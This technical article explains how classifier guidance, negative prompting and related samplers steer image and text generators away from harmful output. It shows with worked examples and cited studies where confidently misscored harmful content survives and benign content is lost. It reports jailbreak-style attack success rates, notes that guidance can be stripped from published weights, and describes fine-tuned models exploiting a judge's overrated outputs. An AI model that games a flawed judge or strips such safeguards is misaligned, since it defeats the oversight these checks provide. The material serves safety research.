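# Classifier guidance for safer image and text generators: lost benign content and surviving harmful content

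## How a safety classifier can steer a generator

Classifier guidance controls what a generative model produces without retraining it. A generative model makes new images or texts that resemble its training data. A classifier is a separate program that computes the probability that an image belongs to some category. When the category is "safe", this probability is the safety score. At each step of generation, guidance adjusts the unfinished image towards a higher safety score. This can spoil harmless images and still let some kinds of harmful images through.

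### How generators make images and text

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality images. Training starts from a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1, where the noise is barely visible, to almost 0, where only noise is visible. A neural network receives the noisy image xₜ and the step number t and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

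To generate an image, the program runs the process backwards. It starts with pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, usually adds a little new randomness, and repeats. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps for most of their images and 25 in a faster variant. Coarse structure appears before detail. In flow matching, a newer family of generators, the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, point out that both families produce an image by applying learned updates one after another.

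The quantity that makes steering possible is the score. Picture every possible image as a point in a landscape, with the height at each point given by the logarithm of that image's probability. The score is the gradient of this landscape, written ∇ log p(x): the direction in which to change the pixels so that the image becomes more probable fastest. (The name is unlucky. The score is a direction, while the safety score is a single number.) A network that predicts noise already supplies it, because the two differ only by a factor:

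∇ log p(xₜ) = − ε(xₜ, t) / √(1 − aₜ)

Here ε(xₜ, t) stands for the network's prediction. The minus sign makes sense, since moving towards more probable images means moving away from noise.

Most text generators write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Guidance has to change the next token's probabilities, because text has no pixels to shift by a small amount. As with images, the output is built in many small steps, and a program can intervene at each one.

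### Adding the classifier's push

Suppose the goal is to draw only safe images from a diffusion model. Bayes' rule expresses the distribution of safe images through two more accessible things, the distribution of all the model's images and the probability that a given image is safe:

p(x | safe) = p(x) · p(safe | x) / p(safe)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient then removes the last term, because p(safe) is the same for every image:

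∇ log p(x | safe) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(safe | x)

The first term on the right is the score that the diffusion model supplies. The second comes from the classifier. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, also yields the effect that a small change in each pixel would have on the classifier's output. In practice a multiplier w, the guidance strength, goes in front of this second term:

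guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w · ∇ log p(safe | x)

With w = 0 the model runs as before, and with w = 1 it follows Bayes' rule. Values above 1 give the classifier more weight than Bayes' rule does. If guidance worked perfectly, the images would follow the distribution p(x) · p(safe | x)ʷ, rescaled to sum to one.

This recipe dates from 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol, then at OpenAI, used it to make more convincing pictures of a chosen class, such as Pembroke Welsh corgis, rather than for safety. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) had already tried the idea on small photographs in ten categories. In Dhariwal and Nichol's sampler, the unguided model predicts a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. Guidance moves the mean to μ + wΣg, where g is the classifier's gradient, and changes nothing else. They needed the multiplier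 w because, at w = 1, their classifier gave the wanted class a probability of around 50% for pictures that visibly did not show it. Raising w fixed this but made the pictures somewhat less varied.

An accurate classifier can still guide a generator badly, because guidance uses the slope of the classifier's output and ordinary training fits only the output's value. For example, a safety score could contain a small ripple, 0.001 · sin(10,000x). The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −10 and +10. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) built a sequence of classifiers along these lines, whose predictions became arbitrarily good while the guidance error grew without limit.

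They also proved that the error in the guidance is bounded when the classifier is smooth enough. If the classifier's predictions differ from the true probabilities by ε² (measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions), the mean squared error of the guidance is at most of the order of d · ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 dimensions, so the classifier's error must be very small for this bound to be useful. They recommend choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy.

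### The same push without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the second program altogether; a short version had appeared at a workshop the year before. They trained one diffusion model in two roles. Usually it received a label c describing the image, and in a random fraction of cases, 10 or 20% in their better runs, it received a blank. Afterwards the same network could make two predictions for the same noisy image, one with the description and one without. The guided score combines them:

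guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w · [∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)]

Bayes' rule explains why this works. Rearranged, it equates the difference in the square brackets with ∇ log p(c | x), which is the gradient a classifier for c would have supplied. Ho and Salimans call this an implicit classifier, with a caveat: the two predictions come from an unconstrained network, so their difference is not in general the gradient of any actual classifier. The neat target distribution of the previous formula is therefore looser here. (Their own w is smaller by one than the w above, which follows the convention of Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.)

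Classifier-free guidance runs the large network twice at every step, whereas a separate classifier could be small and quick. Even so, *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as standard. Reversing the sign of the bracketed term pushes the image away from the description, which is the basis of negative guidance. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) notes that negative guidance is also widely used, though its theory has had less attention.

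### Judging a half-finished image

For much of the generation process, the image looks roughly like television static, which a classifier trained on finished photographs has never seen. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained an ordinary classifier to recognise a single attribute in photographs of faces and then added noise in 400 steps. Its accuracy fell to chance in fewer than 100 steps. In a similar test, *GradCheck* (2024) reports 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 26.65% on noisy ones. Noise also degrades the gradients used to steer the generator. *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models* (2022) traces the failure of a widely used image classifier to its low-confidence predictions on noisy inputs, which gave the sampler no usable direction.

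One answer is to train the classifier on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did. In *GradCheck*, a classifier trained this way stayed above 99% on clean images and reached 64.1% on noisy ones, a respectable result given that the noisiest third had no visible structure left. The range of noise used in training still affects how a classifier steers. In *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models*, a classifier trained on heavy noise led the generator to produce the outline of a husky without the finer detail, while one trained on nearly clean images led it to produce fur but no dog. The training is also tied to one generator's noise, so a new generator may need a new classifier.

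The other answer keeps the ordinary classifier and changes what it looks at. Since the network predicts the noise, simple algebra on the mixing formula gives a prediction of the finished picture, the clean-image estimate:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε(xₜ, t)) / √aₜ

In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) fed this estimate, x̂₀, to off-the-shelf programs, including face recognisers and object detectors, and successfully steered images with all of them. For safety, the guidance term becomes w · ∇ log p(safe | x̂₀), with the gradient still taken with respect to the noisy image xₜ. In *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) built a safety method that scores the same estimate for harmfulness.

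As Lai and colleagues explain, the estimate x̂₀ approximates an average over all the clean images that might lie under the noise, and using it in their place assumes that those images are much alike, which is not true early in generation. If a patch of static could still become a beach scene or a pornographic one, the estimate is a blur of both, and the safety score of that blur may be far from the average of the two scenes' scores. Vaeth and colleagues found that the estimate made the gradients much steadier, though not as steady as those of a noise-trained classifier. Averaging the gradients over successive steps closed much of the remaining gap. Using the estimate also takes far more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

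### Filters, training data and weights

Guidance acts during sampling and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. A filter, by contrast, checks a prompt or a finished image and blocks it or lets it pass, without influencing how the image is generated. Training-data filtering removes unsafe images before the model learns from them. Weight editing changes the weights, by further training or by direct calculation, so that the model no longer readily produces a chosen concept.

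A generator can still produce unsafe images after its training data has been filtered. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on about 8 million images, with and without the 1.2% that a safety classifier had flagged. They then ran 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of them written to elicit unsafe images. Removing every flagged image cut the unsafe share of the output from 20.6% to 16.6%. The researchers suspect that the model still produces unsafe images by combining elements that are harmless on their own. *CGCE* (2025) warns that aggressive filtering can lower image quality, but Friedrich and colleagues measured no such loss, so filtering seems worth using as one layer among several.

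Who can remove a safeguard also depends on where it is applied. A company that runs its model on its own servers can apply guidance to every request. Zheng and colleagues stress that once the company publishes the weights, anyone who has them can run the sampler without the guidance term. Filters can be left out too. Weight edits last longer because they are part of the published model, though retraining can undo them.

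### Lost nudes and surviving pornography

A mode is a distinct cluster of similar outputs to which a generator gives substantial probability. When Dhariwal and Nichol compared their model with an older type of generator, they found modes that the older one lacked, including close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and a fish with nobody holding it. This gap was visible only across many pictures, and the same is true when a safeguard removes a harmless mode.

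Benign variation is the range of harmless outputs that the unguided model would produce. Over-suppression occurs when a safeguard removes, alters or narrows those outputs. Incomplete exclusion occurs when a safeguard reduces some harmful modes but one or more others survive. A single weakness in the classifier can cause both errors. Suppose a model asked for pictures of people produces four modes, and the safety classifier, trained mainly on photographs, has trouble telling a nude in the manner of Titian from pornography in a painted style. The numbers below are invented, and the last column applies the target distribution with w = 1.

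| Mode | Share without guidance | Safety score | Share with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed portraits | 80% | 0.99 | 89.7% |
| Classical nudes | 14% | 0.60 | 9.5% |
| Photographic pornography | 5% | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Painted pornography | 1% | 0.60 | 0.7% |

Guidance has almost eliminated the photographic pornography. It has also cut the share of classical nudes by about a third, and the share of painted pornography by exactly the same proportion, because the two have the same safety score. Modes with the same score always shrink or grow by the same factor, so no value of the guidance strength w could have kept the classical nudes while removing the painted pornography.

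## What happens when the guidance strength is raised

When modes have different safety scores, a higher guidance strength does pull them apart, so turning it up is the natural thing to try when harmful content gets through. The target distribution, which guidance would sample from if it worked exactly, shows what to expect. Writing s(x) for the safety score of an output x, it is

p_w(x) = p(x) · s(x)ʷ / Z_w

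The rescaling factor Z_w is the sum of p(x) · s(x)ʷ over all possible outputs.

The factor s(x)ʷ lowers the weight of low-scoring content, but it never sets that weight to zero unless the score itself is zero. Most classifiers end in a function whose value always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so in theory no output ever disappears. Comparing two outputs a and b gives the clearest view of what w does, because Z_w cancels:

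p_w(a) / p_w(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] · [s(a) / s(b)]ʷ

Each extra unit of strength halves a's share relative to b if a has half the score of b, but reduces it by only 4% if a has 96% of the score of b.

### A trade between safety and staying close to the model

The target distribution is also the best compromise between two aims. Take any distribution q over outputs and give it the value

w · (average of log s(x) under q) − KL(q ‖ p)

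The first term rewards high safety scores, and the KL divergence penalises distance from the original model. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) proves that a formula of this kind has exactly one maximiser. With log s as the reward, that maximiser is p_w. The same proof implies that no other distribution with the same average log-score is as close to the original model. The guidance strength therefore sets how much extra distance from the original model a given gain in log-score justifies.

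This also explains why no output's probability falls to zero. As the probability approaches zero, the reduction in penalty per unit of probability returned to the output grows without limit, while the loss in log-score per unit stays fixed. The optimum is at the small probability where the two balance.

Developers use the same kind of objective, a reward minus a KL penalty, to fine-tune language models on human preferences. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. On that reading, s(x)⁵ is the probability that five independent classifiers would all pass x, if each passed it with probability s(x). Guidance at w = 5 uses one classifier's score five times, which adds no information that could correct the classifier's errors.

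### Four modes at three strengths

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's output has four modes and that every output in a mode has the same score. Ordinary benign content makes up 70% of the output and scores 0.99. Benign content near the boundary makes up 20% and scores 0.60. Harmful content that the classifier recognises makes up 8% and scores 0.05, and harmful content that it misses makes up 2% and scores 0.95.

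At w = 1, each share is multiplied by its score:

- Ordinary benign: 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693
- Borderline benign: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120
- Recognised harm: 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004
- Unrecognised harm: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

The products add up to Z₁ = 0.836, and dividing each one by this total gives the new shares. Ordinary benign content, for example, gets 0.693 / 0.836 = 82.9%. For higher strengths, the score is raised to the power w before multiplying, so 0.60 becomes 0.60⁵ = 0.078 at w = 5 and 0.60²⁰ = 0.000037 at w = 20. The table gives each product, with the resulting share in brackets.

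| Mode | Unguided | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | 70% | 0.693 (82.9%) | 0.6657 (95.5%) | 0.5725 (98.8%) |
| Borderline benign | 20% | 0.120 (14.4%) | 0.0156 (2.2%) | 0.000007 (0.001%) |
| Recognised harm | 8% | 0.004 (0.48%) | 0.00000003 (almost 0) | almost 0 |
| Unrecognised harm | 2% | 0.019 (2.27%) | 0.0155 (2.2%) | 0.0072 (1.2%) |
| Total (Z_w) | | 0.836 | 0.6967 | 0.5797 |

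Raising the guidance strength w from 0 to 1 achieves most of the reduction in harmful content, cutting it from 10% of the output to about 2.8%. Going from w = 1 to w = 5 removes only another half a percentage point of harmful content, along with 12 points of borderline benign content. By w = 20, the borderline benign content is almost gone, yet more than 1% of outputs are still harmful.

The unrecognised harm's share of outputs rises at first, because guidance shrinks the borderline content and the recognised harm much faster. The share peaks at about 2.3%, between w = 2 and w = 3, and returns to its original 2% only at about w = 8. By then, borderline benign content has fallen from 20% to 0.5%. Reducing unrecognised harm to one output in a thousand would take a strength of about 81, at which fewer than one output in a billion billion would be borderline benign content.

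A slightly worse mistake by the classifier reverses the trend. If the unrecognised harm scores 0.995 instead of 0.95, its product at w = 20 is 0.02 × 0.995²⁰ = 0.0181. The total becomes 0.5906, and the harm's share rises to 3.1%. It now outscores even ordinary benign content, so raising w makes it more common at any strength. The growth is slow because the two scores are so close, and the harmful mode would overtake the benign one only at a strength of about 700, which no sampler would use.

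### Discarding finished outputs instead

Rejection sampling is a blunter safeguard that scores each finished output, discards it if the score falls below a fixed threshold, and tries again. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that when every attempt comes from the unmodified model, the accepted texts follow exactly the model's own distribution, restricted to texts that pass, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The average number of attempts is one divided by the acceptance rate.

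In the example, discarding outputs that score below 0.5 removes only the recognised harm. The other 92% of outputs pass, so an accepted output takes 1 / 0.92 = 1.09 attempts on average. Unrecognised harm makes up 2.2% of the accepted outputs, the same share as under guidance at w = 5, but borderline benign content makes up 21.7%, compared with 2.2% under guidance. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would discard the borderline content and increase the share of unrecognised harm to 2.8%. A threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 would remove the unrecognised harm, but only because the example gives every output in a mode the same score. If that harm scored 0.995, no threshold could remove it without also removing all the benign content.

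Rejection sampling becomes slow when few outputs pass. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, compared it with guidance on small photographs, using harmless constraints such as a minimum proportion of red pixels. The unguided model met that constraint 30.8% of the time. Guidance at a strength of 2 raised this to 97.2% and needed a third of the sampling time per passing image. When they tightened the constraint so that only 1.7% of unguided images passed, rejection sampling needed about 59 attempts per passing image. Guidance took less than a fiftieth of the sampling time per passing image, and between 95.5% and 99.0% of its images passed.

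Those figures favour guidance when the desired property is rare, but ordinary requests usually produce safe outputs. Jaiswal and Farooque's guidance added about 6% to the computation for each step, compared with 9% for retries in the four-mode example, so computation is hardly a reason to choose one over the other. It matters more when a prompt makes harmful content likely and most attempts fail. Even with guidance, up to 4.5% of images violated the strict constraint, so it is still worth checking the finished output.

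For text, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) raises the acceptance rate by recording each opening that cannot lead to a valid text and subtracting its probability from later draws. The results still follow the exact distribution. The method should help most where a few words can break a rule, as with a syntax error in computer code.

Rejection sampling can also produce the target distribution p_w exactly, if the program accepts each finished output with probability s(x)ʷ instead of applying a fixed cutoff to the score. The acceptance rate is then Z_w, the total in the bottom row of the table, so at w = 20 each accepted output takes 1.7 attempts on average. Unrecognised harm would still make up 1.2% of the results, and a better sampler would not remove it because the error is in the score.

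### The argument that enough guidance excludes harm

The case for simply turning up the strength rests on three premises:

1. The safety score ranks every harmful output below every benign one.
2. The sampler reaches the target distribution.
3. Extra strength costs little that is benign.

If the ranking holds, the ratio of a harmful score to a benign score is always below 1, so raising it to a high enough power makes it as small as desired. If the sampler also follows the target, the harmful share of real outputs shrinks in the same way. The result is useful only if the premise about lost benign content holds too, since a generator that always produces the same harmless picture is also safe.

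The sampler does not generally reach the target. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived the guided distribution for a simplified model and found exaggerated features and a bias towards a single point. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that generators that fill in masked tokens depart from the target at every positive strength. Guidance also loses benign content, as the borderline mode shows, and Dhariwal and Nichol saw a standard measure of variety fall from 0.63 to 0.44 when they guided an image model at a strength of 10.

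The ranking premise needs the closest examination, because the other two are irrelevant if it fails. Even a perfect ranking, however, is a better argument for a filter than for strong guidance. Suppose some harmful content scores 0.58 and the borderline benign content scores 0.60. Making that harmful content a hundred times rarer relative to the borderline content takes a guidance strength of about 136. Guidance would remove the harmful content at a much lower strength, but it would remove the borderline content too, since both score far below 0.99. A filter that rejects everything below 0.59 would remove the harmful content and keep all the benign content.

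### Calibration and ranking

A classifier's scores are well calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 90% of the outputs scoring 0.9 are safe. They rank well if harmful outputs score lower than benign ones. A classifier can have either property without the other. In the four-mode example, 90% of the unguided output is benign, so a classifier that gave every output a score of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated. But it could not distinguish harmful outputs from benign ones, so guidance with it would change nothing. Squaring every score spoils calibration but preserves the ranking. The loss of calibration matters little for guidance, because squared scores at w = 5 have the same effect as the original scores at w = 10.

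Miscalibration can also make guidance less effective at removing harmful content. Overconfident classifiers push their scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves little difference between the high scores of ordinary benign content and those of unrecognised harmful content. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score, log(s / (1 − s)), by a single fitted number. In the example, dividing by 2 turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.95 into 0.81. At w = 5, this reduces unrecognised harmful content from 2.2% to 1.6% of the output, while borderline benign content stays at 2.2%. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so if the harmful content starts at 0.995, it still has the highest score at any temperature.

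The two properties can differ widely in moderation models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on seven safety benchmarks with roughly equal numbers of benign and harmful items. Temperature scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0 without changing their verdicts or the order of their confidence. Among the five models that Hu ranked, all small open ones of an older generation, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its confidence was fairly accurate on benign items but badly off on harmful ones, which the average error did not show. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, still missed 19% of the harmful items.

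A miss rate depends on the threshold chosen, so it is only indirect evidence about ranking. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured ranking directly in guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Their measure averages over all possible thresholds and reaches 100 only if every harmful item ranks as more dangerous than every benign one. Qwen3Guard, the best of 13 models, averaged 94.06 across six benchmarks, and no model reached 100 on any of them. Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, averaged slightly lower, at 92.66, but was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.0875 against Qwen3Guard's 0.1384. Qwen3Guard also gave substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. The unrecognised harm in the example, with its score of 0.95, is this kind of mistake.

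Guard models have long been overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), even the best-calibrated model for judging prompts had an average calibration error of 14.4%, and several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

The evidence on images is more limited. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image safety classifiers with human labels on 400 generated pictures and found agreement of 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2%. Some of the disagreements might disappear with a different cutoff, so these figures do not measure how well the classifiers rank pictures by harmfulness. The two human annotators also disagreed on some pictures before settling on a common label, which casts some doubt on the premise that harmful and benign content divide cleanly.

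### Why confident mistakes survive the push

Guidance pushes least where the classifier is most confident that the content is safe. Most classifiers compute an internal number z and convert it to a score by s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient that guidance uses then simplifies to

∇ log s = (1 − s) · ∇z

The factor 1 − s is 0.95 for the recognised harm and 0.05 for the unrecognised harm. If z is equally sensitive to the pixels in both cases, the unrecognised harm gets a push 19 times weaker. If the unrecognised harm scored 0.995, its push would be 190 times weaker.

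Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments show that this uneven push helps. The lower an image scored, the larger the step it received. When they gave every image an equal step, with the same average size, the share that met the constraint fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points. Larger steps for low-scoring images make guidance efficient against what the classifier recognises. But high-scoring images get small steps, so guidance barely changes those the classifier has wrongly scored high. Overconfidence also weakens guidance towards the right answer. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that classifiers often became nearly certain of an image's category while it was still unfinished, so the push faded early. Training the classifier for better calibration improved a standard measure of image quality by about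 3%.

Some targets use one minus the probability of harm as the safety score. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *ContrastiveCFG* that these targets keep harmful content out only if the classifier gives all of it a probability of harm close to 1. In their toy example, a mode that mixed wanted and unwanted points survived.

Ordinary testing can easily miss these mistakes. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning against an imperfect automatic judge. In their idealised form, this fine-tuning follows the same formula as p_w, with the judge's score in place of log s. In one of their models, the judge overrates a few rare bad outputs. Its average error looks small because typical samples hardly ever include those outputs, but the fine-tuned model concentrates on them as optimisation pressure increases. They therefore chose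 examples for human labelling from a distribution tilted towards the outputs that optimisation might favour. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with these labels reduced the problem, while labels on the original model's typical outputs did not. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to have people label high-scoring outputs from the strongly guided generator, where the classifier's confident mistakes make up most of the remaining harm.

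## Pushing towards safe content and pushing away from harmful content

Guidance can use a separate classifier or, in negative guidance, the generator's own predictions with and without a description of the harmful content. Both reduce harmful output, but their target distributions can be very different, and sampling from some of them changes harmless images a lot.

### Steering with an outside measure of harm

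Carvajal Reyes and colleagues built their sampler for Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with published weights. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. To measure harm, the sampler uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The harm score h is the similarity between the picture and a phrase such as "violence and nudity". Each step then runs as follows:

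1. Predict the noise and compute the clean-image estimate x̂₀.
2. Decode the estimate and calculate its harm score.
3. If the score is at least 0.23, replace x̂₀ with x̂₀ − γ · ∇ log h(x̂₀), where γ = 75 sets the size of the shift. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Compute the next, slightly cleaner image from the result.

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues added the threshold in step 3, a form of gating, because a harm score can be unreliable for images unlike those its classifier was trained on. Unlike the methods described earlier, which differentiate with respect to the noisy image, this one differentiates with respect to the clean-image estimate. This saves memory because the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the diffusion network. A developer could replace CLIP with any other differentiable classifier, including an outside auditor's.

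The sampler was tested on prompts written by real users that tend to produce violent, harassing or sexual images. NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, found them in 15.9% of the unguided images. Guidance with the single phrase "violence and nudity" cut this to 8.5%, and guidance with four separate phrases cut it to 5.3%. A version of the model with edited weights did slightly better, at 4.0%. Guidance had less effect on harmful content in general. Q16, a classifier for a wider range of disturbing images, flagged 30.8% of the unguided images and 26.6% of those guided with the single phrase. With phrases from Stable Diffusion's own filter, which covers only sexual content, the figure rose to 35.9%.

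Captions of everyday photographs produced almost the same pictures with guidance as without it. The average similarity between picture and caption was 0.320 without guidance and between 0.313 and 0.319 with it. This measurement isn't independent of the guidance, since both used CLIP, but an automatic rating of visual appeal also fell only slightly on these captions, by at most 0.13 points from 5.08. On the risky prompts, the rating fell by 0.34 to 0.40 points.

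### Moving the prompt instead of the image

A text-to-image model first converts the prompt into a list of numbers, the text embedding, which the diffusion network receives at every step. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) leave the noisy image alone and adjust this embedding. Their method, Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), scores the clean-image estimate with a safety function g, finds the change in the embedding c that would raise the score fastest, and makes a small change in that direction:

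c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂₀)

The number ρ sets the size of the change. The network then predicts the noise again with the new embedding. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence in each exposed body part it detects. For violence, g is minus the CLIP similarity between the picture and a text about violence.

Na and colleagues worked out what this does to the images. Write d for the gradient ∇_c g. For small ρ,

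log p(x | c + ρd) ≈ log p(x | c) + ρ · d · ∇_c log p(x | c)

An image with a higher safety score gains probability only if the change that makes the prompt safer also makes that image more likely. The images therefore tend to be ones the model would produce for some nearby prompt, while changing the pixels directly can produce any image the classifier scores as safe.

They illustrated the difference with points scattered around (1, 0) and a safety score that peaks at (1, 2). The correct safe distribution is centred halfway between, at (1, 1), and pushing the points directly reached it. They then replaced the score with one that ranks every point in the same order but falls off with the fourth power of the distance instead of the square. The direct push ended up further from the correct distribution, while STG was affected less. No guidance strength can undo this reshaping. The example favours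 STG, since the "prompt" is the centre of the cloud, and moving it shifts all the points together.

On prompts designed to elicit nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, STG reduced the attack success rate from 92% to as little as 8%. On newer models, the rate for violent prompts fell from 89% to 30% with FLUX and from 96% to 23% with SDXL. For harmless captions, Na and colleagues compared the output with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far apart two sets of images are. The distance was 22.0 with STG, 23.2 without guidance and 26.9 with a direct push on the image.

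STG takes a lot of computing. Generating a batch of four images took 15.8 seconds and 8.2 gigabytes of memory without guidance, but 24 to 51 seconds, depending on the settings, and 45 gigabytes with STG. Half-precision arithmetic reduced this to between 14 and 35 seconds and 23 gigabytes, with hardly any change in safety.

The nudity tests used NudeNet both to guide generation and to score the images, which may have made the results look better than they were. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) later reported much less favourable results for STG, with attack success rates of 27% to 33% on nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a collection that Na and colleagues had also used, and up to 58% on other collections. Choi and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a different sampler, so neither set of figures is conclusive about how safe STG is.

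### What negative prompting aims at

Many image generators let users enter a second, negative prompt for things they don't want to see. Entering a description of harmful content there gives the simplest form of negative guidance:

guided score = ∇ log p(x) − w · [∇ log p(x | harm) − ∇ log p(x)]

As in classifier-free guidance, the bracketed difference stands for ∇ log p(harm | x). The implied target distribution is therefore proportional to

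p(x) / p(harm | x)ʷ

A safety classifier with an accurate score would instead aim at p(x) · (1 − p(harm | x))ʷ. Multiplying by the probability of safety gives very different results from dividing by the probability of harm. In the following invented example, every picture in a mode has the same probability of harm, and w = 1.

| Mode | Share without guidance | Probability of harm | Share after dividing by the probability of harm | Share after multiplying by the probability of safety |
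|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 60% | 0.001 | 97.5% | 64.4% |
| Clothed portraits | 30% | 0.02 | 2.4% | 31.6% |
| Medical illustrations | 5% | 0.30 | 0.03% | 3.8% |
| Pornography | 5% | 0.95 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Both formulas remove most of the pornography. Because landscapes are twenty times less likely to be harmful than clothed portraits, division also removes more than 90% of the portraits, even though 98% of them are harmless. If the landscapes had zero probability of harm, their weight would be infinite, and the distribution could not be rescaled to add up to one. Koulischer and colleagues point out that a good classifier makes this problem worse, since it should give most harmless images a probability near zero.

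Negative prompting can also push benign images much harder than harmful ones. In a simple example, each image is a single number. Half the images are harmful and normally distributed around −2, the other half are benign and normally distributed around +2, and both distributions have a variance of 1. Bayes' rule gives p(harm | x) = 1 / (1 + e⁴ˣ), so at w = 1 negative prompting adds a push of 4 · (1 − p(harm | x)) to the right. This push is about 0.001 at the centre of the harmful distribution and about 4 at the centre of the benign one.

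For these clusters, p(x) / p(harm | x) puts nearly all the probability around +6, four standard deviations from where the benign images were. The total would be infinite if the harmful cluster had a variance below 0.5. Chang and colleagues saw a similar shift in a two-class example, where negative prompting moved even the clusters that contained nothing unwanted.

Real images have far more dimensions than such small examples, and their categories overlap. Koulischer and colleagues caution against reading too much into the examples, because negative prompting has proved useful in practice. Still, negative prompting pushes with a fixed strength, so it changes images unrelated to the negative prompt.

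### An early fix: Safe Latent Diffusion

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) limited the push with a rule of thumb. The method, first released in 2022, uses a fixed safety prompt of 20 terms, ranging from hate and nudity to theft and cruelty. At each step the network predicts the noise three times: with the user's prompt, with the safety prompt and with a blank one. The sampler moves towards the user's prompt as usual and subtracts a safety term

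μ · (ε_safety − ε_blank)

where the ε's are the noise predictions. The multiplier μ takes a separate value for each number in the compressed image. If the user's prediction minus the safety prediction falls below a threshold λ, then μ is the size of that difference times a scale factor, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise it is 0. The method can therefore change one part of a picture and leave the rest.

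Guidance starts only after a warm-up period, so that the picture's composition can form. A momentum term strengthens the guidance wherever its direction stays the same from step to step. This term builds up during the warm-up, which helps remove harmful content that has already formed. Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and tested them on the I2P benchmark, which contains 4,703 prompts from real users, with ten images per prompt. The last column gives the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

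| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale factor | Threshold λ | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

Ordinary negative prompting with the same terms gave 18%. The weak setting usually removes superficial splatters of blood but may leave a nude in an oil painting. The medium setting tended to cover nude figures with something like a bikini, and the stronger settings with something closer to a dress. At the maximum setting, the threshold is so high that the method behaves much like negative prompting.

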